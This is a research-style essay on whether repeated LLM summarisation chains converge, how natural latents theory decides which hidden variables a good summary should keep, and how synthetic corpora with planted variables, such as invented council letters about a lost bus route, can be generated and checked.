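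With sampling, most chains kept producing new wording. Geng and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini for 500 rounds at a temperature of 0.7. Depending on the collection, between 66 and 76 per cent of chains still produced at least one new sentence in the last 50 rounds. They counted a sentence as new if any character differed, so a chain could have settled on a meaning long before then.

They also used the first half of each chain to estimate how often its common sentences would appear in the long run. These estimates predicted the second half less accurately than assuming the sentences would appear as often as before. The researchers concluded that the chains had not settled into a steady pattern even after 500 rounds. The convergence-to-prior result, which concerns the long run, may therefore have little bearing on such chains.

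These results seem to conflict with the paraphrasing loops that persisted at a high temperature. One likely reason is that the earlier experiment used only the most probable of ten generated candidates in each round, which removes much of the randomness.

Longer texts also repeat less often. When GPT-4o mini rephrased whole paragraphs with sampling, it rarely repeated a paragraph exactly within 50 rounds, although it often repeated individual sentences. A summary of a corpus would usually be at least a paragraph long, so an exact repeat may take many rounds.

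### A region the model prefers

Wu and colleagues found much faster settling when GPT-5.5 revised conference abstracts. If Δₜ is the average share of characters that changed in round t, counting from zero, their results with the default temperature closely followed the curve

Δₜ ≈ 0.0585 e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

The first term shrinks by about 60 per cent each round. The second is a floor of 0.7 per cent, left by small residual edits.

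At temperature 0, where the model nearly always picks the most probable word, all 50 abstracts went through at least one round unchanged, on average after 2.6 rounds. At the default temperature, 47 of the 50 did, but 22 abstracts changed in the final round, including 19 that had gone through an earlier round unchanged. Even at temperature 0, four abstracts changed in the final round, so one unchanged round is not enough to establish a fixed point.

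The researchers interpret the curve as movement towards their "model-preferred" region, but they compared each abstract only with other versions of itself, so they did not measure whether the 50 abstracts became more like one another. The abstracts cannot have become the same text, because all ten rounds of edits add up to about 17 per cent of the characters on the fitted curve, and abstracts on different subjects differ by far more than that. The region is probably a style of scientific writing that many different papers can share. A second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, judged ten of the abstracts and gave the final versions full marks for technical fidelity.

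The prompt also helped to produce the stability by telling GPT-5.5 to avoid unnecessary paraphrasing and to leave a sentence alone if it was already optimal. A model that follows those instructions will eventually stop editing, which it couldn't do if it had to rephrase the text every time.

Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, reports a starker contrast between prompts. A small model, DeepSeek-R1 8B, started from a sentence about music's power to connect people and ran for 50 rounds at a temperature of 0.8. One prompt asked it to make the sentence slightly more natural while preserving the meaning. Similarity between successive versions stayed between 0.82 and 0.95 on a scale calibrated to human judgements, and similarity to the original levelled off near 0.75. The other prompt asked for a one-sentence summary followed by an abstract negation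 of its main idea. Similarity between successive versions then fluctuated mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, and no stable group of versions formed.

The two negations didn't lead back to the original idea, presumably because the summary and the abstract wording lost too much of it. Tacheny concludes that the prompt, rather than the model, determines how a chain behaves, but an experiment with one model can't rule out differences between models. The experiment also used only one starting sentence, so it couldn't show whether different texts would end up in the same place.

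In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate text back and forth between languages and found that distortion built up over the rounds. Restrictive prompts and temperature control reduced the distortion but didn't eliminate it.

### Do different texts end in the same place?

Comparing chains that start from different texts is more informative than convergence alone, which fits both readings of a stable summary. If all the chains end at the same text, a reader can't tell from it which document a chain started from, but if the final texts differ in content, something from the documents may have survived.

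The evidence suggests that different starting texts settle on different endpoints when models paraphrase or carefully revise them. It is less clear whether this holds for looser instructions. The piece about authentic relationships could have come from almost any personal message, but Perez and colleagues measured how the texts' scores converged, not whether their subjects converged.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) provides good evidence that models have characteristic ways of discussing things, but much weaker evidence that they forget what they are discussing. Seven models debated 20 controversial topics, sometimes with copies of themselves. When a model debated itself, its later responses ended up in a region that depended on the model rather than the topic. However, the researchers centred the data by topic before comparing the responses, which removes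 what the responses on each topic have in common. Debates about two different subjects could therefore end in the same region without containing the same claims.

The table lists what the researchers knew about their material in advance. None of them generated documents from a hidden variable that the model was supposed to recover.

| Experiment | Task | What the researchers knew in advance |
|---|---|---|
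| Acerbi and Stubbersfield | Summarising stories and product reports | The type of each stated item, such as negative or social |
| Perez and colleagues | Rephrasing, taking inspiration, continuing | Scores for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length |
| *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* | Paraphrasing | The dataset each text came from |
| Wu and colleagues | Revising abstracts | The title and year of each paper |
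| Geng and colleagues | Rephrasing and translating | The collection each text came from |
| Tacheny | Rewriting, or summarising and negating | The single starting sentence |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Translating back and forth | The original text |
| *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* | Debating | The topic, which the models also knew |

Different endpoints can also arise by chance, since two chains from the same text may drift apart. Ruling this out requires checking that chains from different texts end further apart than repeated chains from the same text. Perez and colleagues ran five chains per text for each model and instruction and published the data, so someone could make this comparison for content without new chains.

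Even a clear difference would not show that a model can find a hidden variable. If a model rephrased each of the council's 400 letters for 50 rounds, a letter about a distant playground would probably still be about a distant playground. All the evidence for the lost bus route could survive without any of the final texts mentioning a bus. To recover the route, a summariser has to compare many letters and state a fact that appears in none of them, but each chain in these experiments started from only one text.

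## Which hidden variables should a good summary keep?

A summariser that misses a planted variable has failed only if a good summary ought to contain it. Suppose the experimenter had also decided which of the council's 400 writers own a dog, and a single letter mentions one in passing. A good summary could leave that out. The experimenter needs a rule that separates this case from the lost bus route, and must choose it before reading any summaries, because afterwards it is easy to dismiss any omission as a detail.

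Wentworth and Lorell's work on natural latents offers a rule for which hidden variables a good summary should keep. They were studying when one mind's concepts can be translated into another's, not how to summarise. But their conditions concern only the data and the hidden variable, so an experimenter can check them without running a summariser.

### Mediation and redundancy

A hidden variable Λ mediates between the parts X₁, …, Xₙ of the data if the parts are independent of one another given Λ. The standard example in *Natural Latents* is a die of unknown bias. Someone who sees 500 rolls with too many sixes will expect more sixes, so the rolls are informative about one another. But if they already know the bias, they learn nothing about the next roll from the earlier ones.

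Λ is redundant if each part alone is enough to determine it. If someone cuts a photograph of a bike into small patches, any one patch may show the bike's colour. Real data rarely allow certainty, so the condition has an approximate form:

H(Λ|X_j) ≤ ε for every part j

Here H is entropy, the average uncertainty that remains about Λ after reading part j. It is measured in bits, and an unseen toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Mediation also has an error, which for two parts is I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the information each part still gives about the other once Λ is known.

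A natural latent is a variable that satisfies both conditions, at least approximately. One example is the temperature of a gas that has settled in a closed container. Measuring any moderately large chunk of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and chaotic collisions make the detailed motion in well-separated chunks independent given that temperature.

The die is a less clean example, because one roll gives very little information about the bias. Redundancy therefore fails if each roll is a separate part, so Wentworth and Lorell treat the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as another. Each batch then gives about the same estimate of the bias. But 500 rolls can't determine the bias to ten decimal places, so only a rounded version is redundant, and the batches are still slightly dependent given the rounded value. This trade-off is common, because a detailed variable mediates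 better while a coarse one is easier to read from each part.

### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

The central theorem is that if a variable Λ mediates between the parts and a variable Λ′ is redundant across the same parts, then Λ determines Λ′.

In the exact case with two parts, redundancy means that Λ′ can be computed from either part alone, so Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Given Λ, mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But they are also always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. So each value of Λ allows only one value of Λ′.

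If the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty left about Λ′ is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error:

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

This follows from splitting the uncertainty into the part that X₁ removes and the part that it leaves:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁,Λ)

The last term is at most ε_red, because X₁ nearly determines Λ′. The term before it is the information that X₁ and Λ′ share given Λ. X₂ also nearly determines Λ′, so this term is at most ε_med + ε_red, where ε_med is the information that X₁ and X₂ share given Λ.

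Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority side is nearly redundant, because the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty, on average, about the majority in the first. By the theorem, the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair.

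A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, so by the theorem, every other mediator contains at least as much information as it does, and every other redundant variable contains at most as much. Two natural latents over the same parts must therefore contain the same information.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and each explains the connection between them with a hidden variable that mediates. If Alice's variable is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, so his variable can be translated into hers. No other kind of variable guarantees this, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable. Both mediate trivially, so Alice's variable has to be readable from each of them, which is the redundancy condition.

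The same argument applies if we replace Bob with a summary. Suppose a note on one of the council's letters records only the topic, parks. If the letter's opening paragraph complains about the distance to the playground, a later paragraph is more likely to complain about distance too, so the topic doesn't fully explain what the paragraphs have in common. A note that fully explained it would have to let a reader work out whether the writer lost the bus, at least as far as each part of the letter reveals it.

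However, a summary can determine a fact without stating it. A summary might report that the same residents complain about distant playgrounds, early school starts and the cost of a second car, without mentioning a bus. Chan, Lang and Jenner make a more extreme version of this point about the whole theory. A message scrambled with a code that is easy to apply but practically impossible to undo still contains all the original information, but it is useless to a reader. An experimenter therefore has to decide whether the summary must name the planted variable or only allow a reader to work it out.

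### One paragraph, five paragraphs, 200 letters

Suppose a clerk knows a letter's topic and wants to work out whether the writer lost the bus. Half the writers did, so the clerk starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Each paragraph points to the right answer with probability 0.8, independently of the others given the topic and the answer. After reading one paragraph, the clerk still has

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits

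With five paragraphs, the remaining uncertainty depends on how many of them agree. All five agree 33 per cent of the time, which leaves 0.01 bits. They split four to one 42 per cent of the time, which leaves 0.11 bits, and three to two 26 per cent of the time, which leaves 0.72 bits. The average is 0.24 bits.

The table shows how this changes with the size of the part. The last column applies the theorem to a letter made of two such parts. It gives the maximum uncertainty about the bus that an exact mediator could leave.

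| Paragraphs in each part | Chance that the majority points the wrong way | Uncertainty left by one part | Upper limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.72 bits | 1.44 bits |
| 3 | 10% | 0.41 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 5 | 6% | 0.24 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 9 | 2% | 0.08 bits | 0.17 bits |

A limit of 1.44 bits is uninformative, since there was only 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the bus in a summary when the parts are single paragraphs, but it gives a strong reason when they are nine paragraphs long, even though the letters are equally informative in both cases. The division also matters if the summariser condenses each paragraph separately before combining the results, because it then has to judge the bus from weak evidence every time and may discard each hint before it can add them up.

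A summary of the whole pile would instead report that around half of the writers lost the same bus route. For this summary, the 400 letters are like rolls of an eight-sided die, with one face for each combination of topic and bus. A single letter is too small a part to use, since it can't show how common any combination is. But two random batches of 200 would each contain about 100 letters from people who lost the route, and a careful reader could find the pattern in either batch.

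The original design has a small flaw. It fixes the total number of writers who lost the bus, so the batches are not independent even for someone who knows the overall pattern. If the total is exactly 200 and the first batch contains 110 of them, the second must contain 90. An experimenter who wants mediation to hold should decide each writer's case by a separate coin toss.

The dog fails on both counts. It isn't redundant, because the rest of the letter doesn't reduce the uncertainty about it. Nothing else in the letter depends on it, so a summary can also explain everything the paragraphs have in common without it. A short summary may rightly drop it. But if 200 letters each had one sentence about a dog, dog ownership would be close to natural over batches of letters, even though it is incidental in each one.

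The rule misses some facts that are worth keeping even though they appear only once. For example, the council will want to know if one resident reports a smell of gas outside a school. Natural latents are about what the parts of a corpus have in common, so leaving out such a fact counts against a summariser only if its instructions asked for one-off facts.

### What a chain can carry

The two conditions describe the documents before anyone summarises them. Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) is about what happens along a chain. It starts from the children's game in which each player whispers a message to the next. The words are usually unrecognisable by the end, but one might still guess the length of the message, because players pass that on fairly reliably.

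Let M₀ be the original message and M₁, M₂ and so on the later versions, each of which depends only on the one before. The information that Mₙ gives about the original, I(M₀;Mₙ), can never increase as n grows, because a player can't restore something they didn't hear. It also can't fall below zero, so it must level off. After that, almost all the remaining information about the original passes from each version to the next.

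*Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* states the last step precisely for variables with finitely many values. According to the post, M₂ contains as much information about M₀ as M₁ does exactly when P(M₀|m₁) = P(M₀|m₂) for every pair of versions m₁ and m₂ that can occur together. This means a reader would draw the same conclusions about the original from either version. Wentworth calls a quantity that matches in this way a deterministic constraint.

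The theorem applies to a closed chain of summaries, with the pile of letters as M₀. If each round has a 10 per cent chance of dropping the bus and no later round restores it, the bus has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten rounds and a 0.5 per cent chance of surviving 50. But if the chance of dropping it starts at 10 per cent and halves with every round, the bus has an 81 per cent chance of never being dropped. In the limiting case, the summary has completely stopped changing, so each round copies it and loses nothing more. At the other extreme, the Bayesian chains that converge to a prior eventually lose all information about where they started.

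The theorem doesn't cover a chain with fresh documents, where information about the letters can increase again.

Leon Lang, one of the three reviewers of Wentworth's work, posted what he called an "uncharitable summary" under the original article. He reads the theorem as two claims. The first, which he considers tautological, is that keeping what the current version implies about the original is enough to predict the original as well as possible. The second is that a chain can't keep losing information forever. He still found the proof non-trivial. The full review adds that the theorems don't show that the surviving information is small, which is what would make it a summary.

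Chan, Lang and Jenner also object that the theorem describes only infinitely long chains, while useful concepts apply at moderate distances. The speed of a rotating gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise would erase information about the speed long before it reached another galaxy. Similarly, a council might learn more from the third summary than from the fiftieth.

### The summariser is part of the channel

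The Telephone Theorem holds regardless of what a summariser passes on. A summariser that keeps only the tone of a text will preserve "angry", and one that keeps only the number of letters will preserve "400". A variable's survival therefore isn't enough to show that it was natural in the documents.

Redundancy can make up for a summariser's omissions if they are random. Suppose a summariser has a 90 per cent chance of missing the hint in each letter, independently of the others. The chance that it misses all 200 hints is less than one in a billion. But if it keeps only the topic of each letter, it loses every hint for the same reason, and repeating the hint in 200 letters doesn't help.

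Wentworth's string example shows the difference well. Someone cuts two new pieces to match a piece of string, throws away the original, and then does the same with each new piece, round after round. Every cut adds a random error, so no single piece is a reliable copy, but the average length changes less each round because there are twice as many errors to cancel out. In the long run, the average is as good as one measurement of the original string with the error of a single cut. If the person instead rounded every piece to the nearest metre, all the pieces in later rounds would agree perfectly, but nobody could recover the original length to better than half a metre. Default categories may affect a summary in much the same way.

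It is therefore best to keep the two results separate. The natural latent conditions can determine in advance, from the documents alone, what a summary of their common content should contain. Running the chain shows what this summariser keeps. If a nearly natural variable disappears, the summariser or its instructions caused the loss. If the summary contains a pattern that the documents lack, the summariser added it.

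Wentworth and Lorell give a reason to expect good summarisers to keep natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains how the parts are connected, so a system that has to predict one part from another with limited capacity should tend to use it. This seems relevant to summaries because a word limit is a limit on capacity. But they present the argument as an intuition rather than a theorem, and it assumes that the system's job is prediction. A summariser trained to produce text that people rate highly may have little need to predict one half of the letters from the other.

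### Objections to the framework

Translation is guaranteed only if Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell showed in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) that near agreement isn't enough. Their counterexample is a channel that takes in a million bits and outputs a million. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰, so about 50 bits of evidence, a tiny amount compared with a million, would be enough to change either one's mind. Yet Alice's natural latent is the whole message and Bob's is empty, and both satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

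One commenter replied that this is how it should be. A short paper describing a decisive experiment might change how neuroscientists divide up the brain, however much data the brain contains. That seems right to methodologists and sceptics only if the evidence arrives, and in a test of summaries it can. In the earlier example with two schemes, each document from the planted scheme provides 1.2 bits of evidence for that scheme on average, so about 42 documents would supply the 50 bits needed to overcome the initial doubt. A summariser that reads all 400 letters properly should therefore overcome it.

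One repair that Wentworth and Lorell suggest is to build each agent's latent by the standard method of redrawing each part of the data from its distribution given the other parts. In the counterexample, Alice and Bob then disagree by only about 100 bits on what each value of a latent implies about the data. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a general bound for this method, but they call it mediocre, and it gets worse as the number of parts grows. Another repair is to define natural latents by the true distribution of the data instead of by each agent's beliefs. Nobody knows that distribution for real text, but the experimenter chooses at least the hidden part of it for a synthetic corpus, which makes this repair much more practical there.

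A more persistent difficulty is that redundancy depends on how a system is divided into parts. Chan, Lang and Jenner describe two particles on a line that are always both to the left of a certain point or both to the right. Each particle's position reveals the side, so the side is redundant. But physicists could equally well describe the same system by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and then the side is no longer redundant. The theory doesn't specify which description is right.

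Text comes divided into letters and paragraphs, but whether a pattern is redundant still depends on how they are grouped. If someone sorted the council's letters into one pile from people who lost their bus route and another from everyone else, the second pile would contain no sign of the lost route, and the pattern would no longer be redundant. It is therefore sensible to fix the parts before the test and divide the letters at random. A pattern that a reader can find in nearly any random half of the letters doesn't depend on one convenient division. The result still depends on the size of the parts, however, and an experimenter who tried several sizes and reported only the best one would be cheating.

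Finally, exact natural latents rarely exist. *Two Classical Answers to “What do Two Variables Share?”* (2026) connects the two conditions with two older measures of what a pair of variables has in common. Wyner's measure is the least information that an exact mediator can carry, and the Gács–Körner measure is the most that one can read with certainty from either variable alone. An exact natural latent requires these measures to be equal, and for most distributions they aren't. According to *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), 1 per cent noise is enough to make them unequal.

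The lost bus route shows how wide the gap can be. If we look only at which way each of two paragraphs from the same letter points, any combination is possible. No shared fact can therefore be read with certainty from each paragraph alone, so the Gács–Körner measure is zero. Wyner's measure is 0.46 bits, which is exactly the information the lost bus route carries about the two paragraphs. For two paragraphs, the route is a perfect mediator but a poor redundant variable.

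The framework is still useful because Wentworth and Lorell designed their theorems to tolerate error, but "natural" becomes a matter of degree. It would be arbitrary to call a variable natural at 0.24 bits and not at 0.41. An experimenter can instead report both errors for each planted variable, along with the parts used to calculate them, and expect more of a summariser as the errors get smaller. In a synthetic corpus, the experimenter can reduce the errors by writing longer letters or making each paragraph a stronger hint about the variable, though how small they are in ordinary text is a separate question.

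## How are documents with known hidden variables generated?

An experimenter can build a synthetic corpus by sampling words from a table of probabilities, by having a language model write prose from a list of hidden values, or by splicing together real sentences that people have already labelled. With sampled words, the experimenter knows the hidden variables exactly, but the documents are unreadable. The other two methods produce readable documents, but the experimenter knows less about what is in them.

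### Sampling words from a topic model

A topic model describes each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of words with their probabilities. The most common version is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). Researchers normally use the model to estimate topics from real documents. To generate a synthetic corpus, they instead fix the topics and have a program draw the words.

The program needs two sets of probabilities. P(t|d) is the share of topic t in document d, and P(w|t) is the probability of word w within topic t. For each position in a document, the program draws a topic from P(t|d), then a word from P(w|t), and records both.

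Shi, Gerlach and colleagues (2019), in *A new evaluation framework for topic modeling algorithms based on synthetic corpora*, added a way to control how hard the topics are to find. Their program assigns every word and every document to one topic, then mixes in noise:

P(w|t) = c δ(w,t) P(w)/P(t) + (1 − c) P(w)

P(t|d) = c δ(d,t) + (1 − c) P(t)

Here δ is 1 if the word or document belongs to topic t and 0 otherwise, P(w) is the word's overall frequency, and P(t) is the topic's overall share. A document contains only words from its own topic when c is 1, while all documents draw on the same words in the same proportions when c is 0, which leaves no topic structure to find. The framework can also use a different c in each equation, add common words such as "the" whose frequency doesn't depend on the topic, or make a word more likely to recur once it has appeared in a document.

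The main experiment had 10 topics, each with a list of 100 words, and 10,000 documents of 100 words each. On average, a share c² + (1 − c²)/10 of a document's words comes from its own topic's list. That is 54 words when c is 0.7 and 18 when c is 0.3, compared with 10 if the topics had no effect.

Shi and colleagues ran four topic-modelling programs on these corpora and compared each word's planted topic with its inferred topic. Their score was 2I/(H + H′), where I is the information the two sets of labels share and H and H′ are their entropies. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, regardless of how the program names its topics.

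All four programs scored zero when c was below about 0.3, even though the planted topics still affected the words. The researchers take this as evidence of an "undetectable" region, like one already known from the study of networks, though four failures can't prove that every method would fail. The programs had to discover the ten word lists as well as each document's topic, which made their task harder. At c = 0.3, someone who already had the lists could usually identify a document's topic by counting, since about 18 words would come from the right list and about nine from each of the others.

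The default settings also affected the results. Two LDA programs analysed the same kind of corpus, with c at 0.7 and the correct number of topics. The first produced topics with clean word lists and documents that mixed several topics. The second produced messy word lists and assigned each document a single topic. The planted structure was mixed in both respects, so each program got one of the two wrong. When both used the second program's settings, their results were almost identical, but with the first program's settings, the second found almost nothing. Because these settings define the programs' priors, comparing the results with the planted structure showed that the programs' descriptions of the corpus came partly from the analyst's expectations.

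A description can also be repeatable and still be wrong, as Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) showed in *Repeatability is not recovery*. They generated 50 corpora from each of five sets of ten topics and ran LDA 50 times on every corpus. When they compared full word probabilities, the inferred topics resembled one another across runs much more than they resembled the planted topics for all five sets. When they compared only the ten most probable words in each topic, the inferred topics matched the planted ones at least as closely as they matched one another for the set whose topics shared no words. Each run started again from the documents, unlike the steps in a chain of summaries, but the results are still a good reason not to treat agreement between runs as recovery.

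In *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models learn about topics simply by predicting text. They generated 10,000 documents of 100 words each by sampling words from five topics, and trained small language models on them from scratch. They then used a simple readout to predict each document's mixture of topics from the model's internal activity. The table shows how often the readout identified the largest topic, which a random guess would get right 20 per cent of the time. A higher α means documents tend to mix the topics more evenly.

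| Model | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer that predicts the next word | 82.8% | 75.5% | 70.5% |
| Small BERT, which fills in missing words | 83.6% | 51.5% | 46.6% |
| Direct predictor, trained on the correct mixtures | 85.8% | 80.9% | 79.4% |
| LDA | 87.0% | 82.6% | 79.6% |

The direct predictor came close to LDA without any language modelling, so the readout may also have accounted for most of the language models' performance. To check, Zhang and colleagues made five corpora, each from a different set of topics, and trained a model on each. For the next-word model, the readout worked well only on documents from the same topics as the model's training corpus, so the model had probably learned those topics. The difference was smaller for BERT. A summariser could likewise represent a planted variable internally but leave it out of its summary.

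When a program samples the words, the experimenter knows the topic of every word and the probability of every draw, and so can calculate how well an ideal reader would do, as well as the mediation and redundancy errors from the theory of natural latents. Given the word lists, a document's topic mixture mediates perfectly between its two halves, because the program draws each word separately. A corpus can still depart slightly from this process. For example, Magsarjav and colleagues replaced some words so that the whole vocabulary appeared in each corpus, which slightly changed the word counts.

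The drawback is that the words are in random order. A language model could list the frequent ones, but the text has no claims or events to summarise. Jerpelea's method of nudging a language model at each word is a compromise, since it produces readable text and still allows an ideal observer's score to be calculated.

### Writing the council's letters

A language model can write the letters, but a separate program should make the random choices. If the experimenter asked the model for 400 letters from varied residents, the model's tendencies would determine which residents lost the bus and what else they had in common.

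The experimenter first writes two lists of complaints for each topic. List A has complaints typical of people who lost their bus, such as a distant playground, and list B has ordinary ones, such as litter. For each letter, the program then does the following:

1. It takes the next topic from a shuffled pack of 400, with 100 cards for each topic.
2. It tosses a coin to decide whether the writer lost the bus.
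3. It chooses a list for each of three paragraphs. If the writer lost the bus, it uses list A with probability 0.8, and otherwise with probability 0.2.
4. It draws a complaint from the chosen list, without repeating any within the letter.
5. It draws the writer's age and tone without looking at the result of the coin toss.

The coin toss replaces the exact half-and-half split in the original design. Three of the results might look like this:

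| Letter | Topic | Lost the bus | Lists for the three paragraphs | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Parks | Yes | A, A, B | Woman in her sixties, polite but tired |
| 42 | Taxes | No | B, A, B | Man in his forties, angry |
| 43 | Schools | Yes | A, A, A | Man in his thirties, cheerful |

The program turns each row into a prompt. For letter 41, the generator receives this:

> Write a letter of about 90 words from a resident to a city council about its parks. The writer is a woman in her sixties, polite but tired. In the first paragraph, she complains that the nearest playground is too far away for her grandson. In the second, she says she no longer visits the rose garden across town. In the third, she complains about litter around the pond. Do not add other complaints, give a reason for the first two, or mention any form of transport.

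It might produce a letter like this one:

> Dear Councillors,
>
> My grandson is four, and the nearest playground is forty minutes from my door. He is worn out before he reaches the swings.
>
> I used to spend Thursday mornings in the rose garden at Hill Park. I have not been since the spring, and I miss the people there.
>
> The pond near my house is no substitute. Last week there were crisp packets all along the bank, and the bin by the gate was overflowing. Could you please send someone to clear it?
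>
> Yours sincerely,
> Margaret Harris

The generator isn't given the bus route, so it can't reveal it directly. But it has added unrequested details, such as "since the spring," which suggests that something changed at a particular time. If that phrase appears in many letters with list A complaints, it becomes an extra clue to the planted variable.

The experimenter could instead tell the generator that the council withdrew this woman's bus service in March, and ask it to let this affect her complaints without mentioning it. The letters would probably be more varied and the hints more natural. However, the experimenter could not control how strong the hints are, and some letters might mention the bus anyway, for example as "the old number 14". Fixed lists of complaints avoid both problems, but they depend on the experimenter's idea of what losing a bus service is like, and the same few dozen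 complaints recur across 400 letters.

Published corpora of this type differ mainly in how deeply they hide the planted values. In *Summary of a Haystack*, Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) built collections of 100 documents for testing summaries. For a topic such as three students preparing for an exam, a language model proposed around nine subtopics and 62 specific facts. The researchers picked facts at random for each document and told a language model to include them all. They ran at least five kinds of check on which facts were in which documents, and made sure that each fact appeared in at least five documents. They could then score a summary on how many of the expected facts it covered. But the documents state those facts explicitly, so a summariser has to find repeated statements rather than infer anything.

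Yukhymenko and colleagues (2024) came closer to hidden variables in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*. They created 300 profiles and had language models write 7,823 online comments as those people. Human readers could not tell the comments from real ones. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), which describes the same dataset, explains that the dataset leaves out explicit clues, so readers must infer traits such as age, income or birthplace from dialect, phrasing and cultural references. The 2025 paper reports 700 labelled attributes, whereas 300 profiles with eight attributes each would contain 2,400. Many of the hidden values may therefore have left no clear trace in the comments.

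A more recent corpus, from *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026), has 10,000 pairs of questions and answers on seven business topics. A program draws the topics, and the model GPT-5.6 Luna writes a brief and then the text. The researchers wanted to train a detector for changes of topic that didn't just spot phrases such as "On a separate note", so they used an explicit phrase in 40 per cent of the texts with several topics, a lighter one in 35 per cent and none in the rest. The same model also checked the texts against their briefs, and it could easily have overlooked its own mistakes.

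When a language model writes the letters, the experimenter knows exactly who lost the bus and which complaints each prompt requested, but has to check the letters to find out whether they all contain those complaints and what else they contain. The figure of 0.8 describes the prompts, so the hints in the letters may be stronger or weaker.

### Recombining real sentences

A corpus made of sentences written by people contains no phrases from a language model. Granese, Villata and Bouveyron (2026), in *Sentence-Level Topic Modeling with Lexical and Contextual Evidence*, started from three collections in which each document already had one label: BBC News articles, Wikipedia articles and posts from 20 online discussion groups.

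To build a corpus with K topics, the program picks K labels from a collection. For each document, it draws one of these as the main topic and takes 12 sentences from an article with that label. It then takes eight more sentences, divided equally among the other topics, with a separate article for each. With five topics, for example, a document has 12 sentences on one topic and two on each of the other four. The sentences from each article stay together in their original order. Each corpus has 700 documents of 20 sentences.

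The researchers used these corpora to test SentenceETM, their own program, which assigns a topic to each sentence from both its words and a numerical representation of its meaning. They scored it with the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is a perfect score and 0 is chance level. On the BBC corpora, it scored 0.76 with two topics and 0.63 with five. BERTopic, which gives every sentence in a document the same topic, scored 0.00 and 0.08 respectively.

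Even if BERTopic had identified the main topic of every document, it would have scored only 0.04 with two topics and 0.25 with five, because 40 per cent of each document is about something else. A summariser that reduces each document to its main subject before comparing them would have the same problem.

SentenceETM scored only 0.27 with nine topics from the discussion groups. Its score on the BBC corpora with five topics fell from 0.63 to 0.44 when a smaller network supplied the numerical representations. An older method that uses only words scored slightly above 0.44.

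Some of the apparent errors were problems with the answer key. The experimenter knows which article each sentence came from, but the label describes the whole article and may not fit every sentence in it. SentenceETM assigned "So to win something like this really feels great" to sport, but the sentence was labeled entertainment. A sentence about Soviet and French tanks was labeled atheism because it came from an atheism discussion group. No reader could recover these labels from the sentences alone, so a perfect score isn't a realistic target.

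Splicing also creates patterns that the original articles don't have, such as words from business and sport appearing in the same document. Granese and colleagues recognised this, so they used the original collections to measure whether the words in each inferred topic belonged together. Requiring 12 sentences on the main topic introduces another bias, since only about half of the BBC articles and a quarter of the discussion posts are long enough.

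The bigger problem for a test of stable summaries is that someone must already have recorded the hidden variable. Existing labels are mostly subjects such as business, sport or music, which a summariser tends to use by default. To plant the lost bus this way, the council would need real letters from people whose travel it already knew about. An experimenter could get around this by planting a rule for combining sentences. In half the documents, for instance, the sentences about sport could always come from articles about injuries and the sentences about business from articles about bankruptcies. Someone would still have to sort the articles, but their shared theme of misfortune would not be one of the labels.

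### Checking the letters before the test

The simplest check on the council's letters is whether a classifier or a human reader can predict the planted value from the text. The experimenter trains a classifier on half the letters, each labelled with its planted value, and tests it on the other half. People who have not seen the values can also read a sample and guess them.

Each paragraph points the right way with probability 0.8, so a reader who knows both lists and goes with the majority of the three paragraphs will be right 89.6 per cent of the time. This is the benchmark for the classifier. If the classifier is right only half the time, the generator has probably ignored the complaints, or the classifier isn't good enough to recognise them. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, the letters must contain some additional clue.

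A good score doesn't show that a summariser could discover the bus. The classifier learns from the correct answers, and it could learn one rule about playgrounds and another about second cars without connecting them. So it is worth giving a few people the letters sorted into two piles, with and without the lost bus, and asking them what the difference is. If they can't name transport even with the letters sorted, it would be unfair to expect a summariser to do so.

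The experimenter next looks for words that give the answer away. A search for "bus", "route" and "stop" will catch the obvious cases, and a program can find others by comparing how often each word occurs in the two groups, separately for each topic. With 2,000 different words and a threshold that chance alone passes one time in 20, up to 100 harmless words could be flagged, so the experimenter should confirm any finding on letters that the search didn't use. Some differences have to remain because the hints consist of words, so "playground" and "far" can differ between the groups, but a phrase such as "since the spring" should not. No single word should predict the bus nearly as well as the whole letter does.

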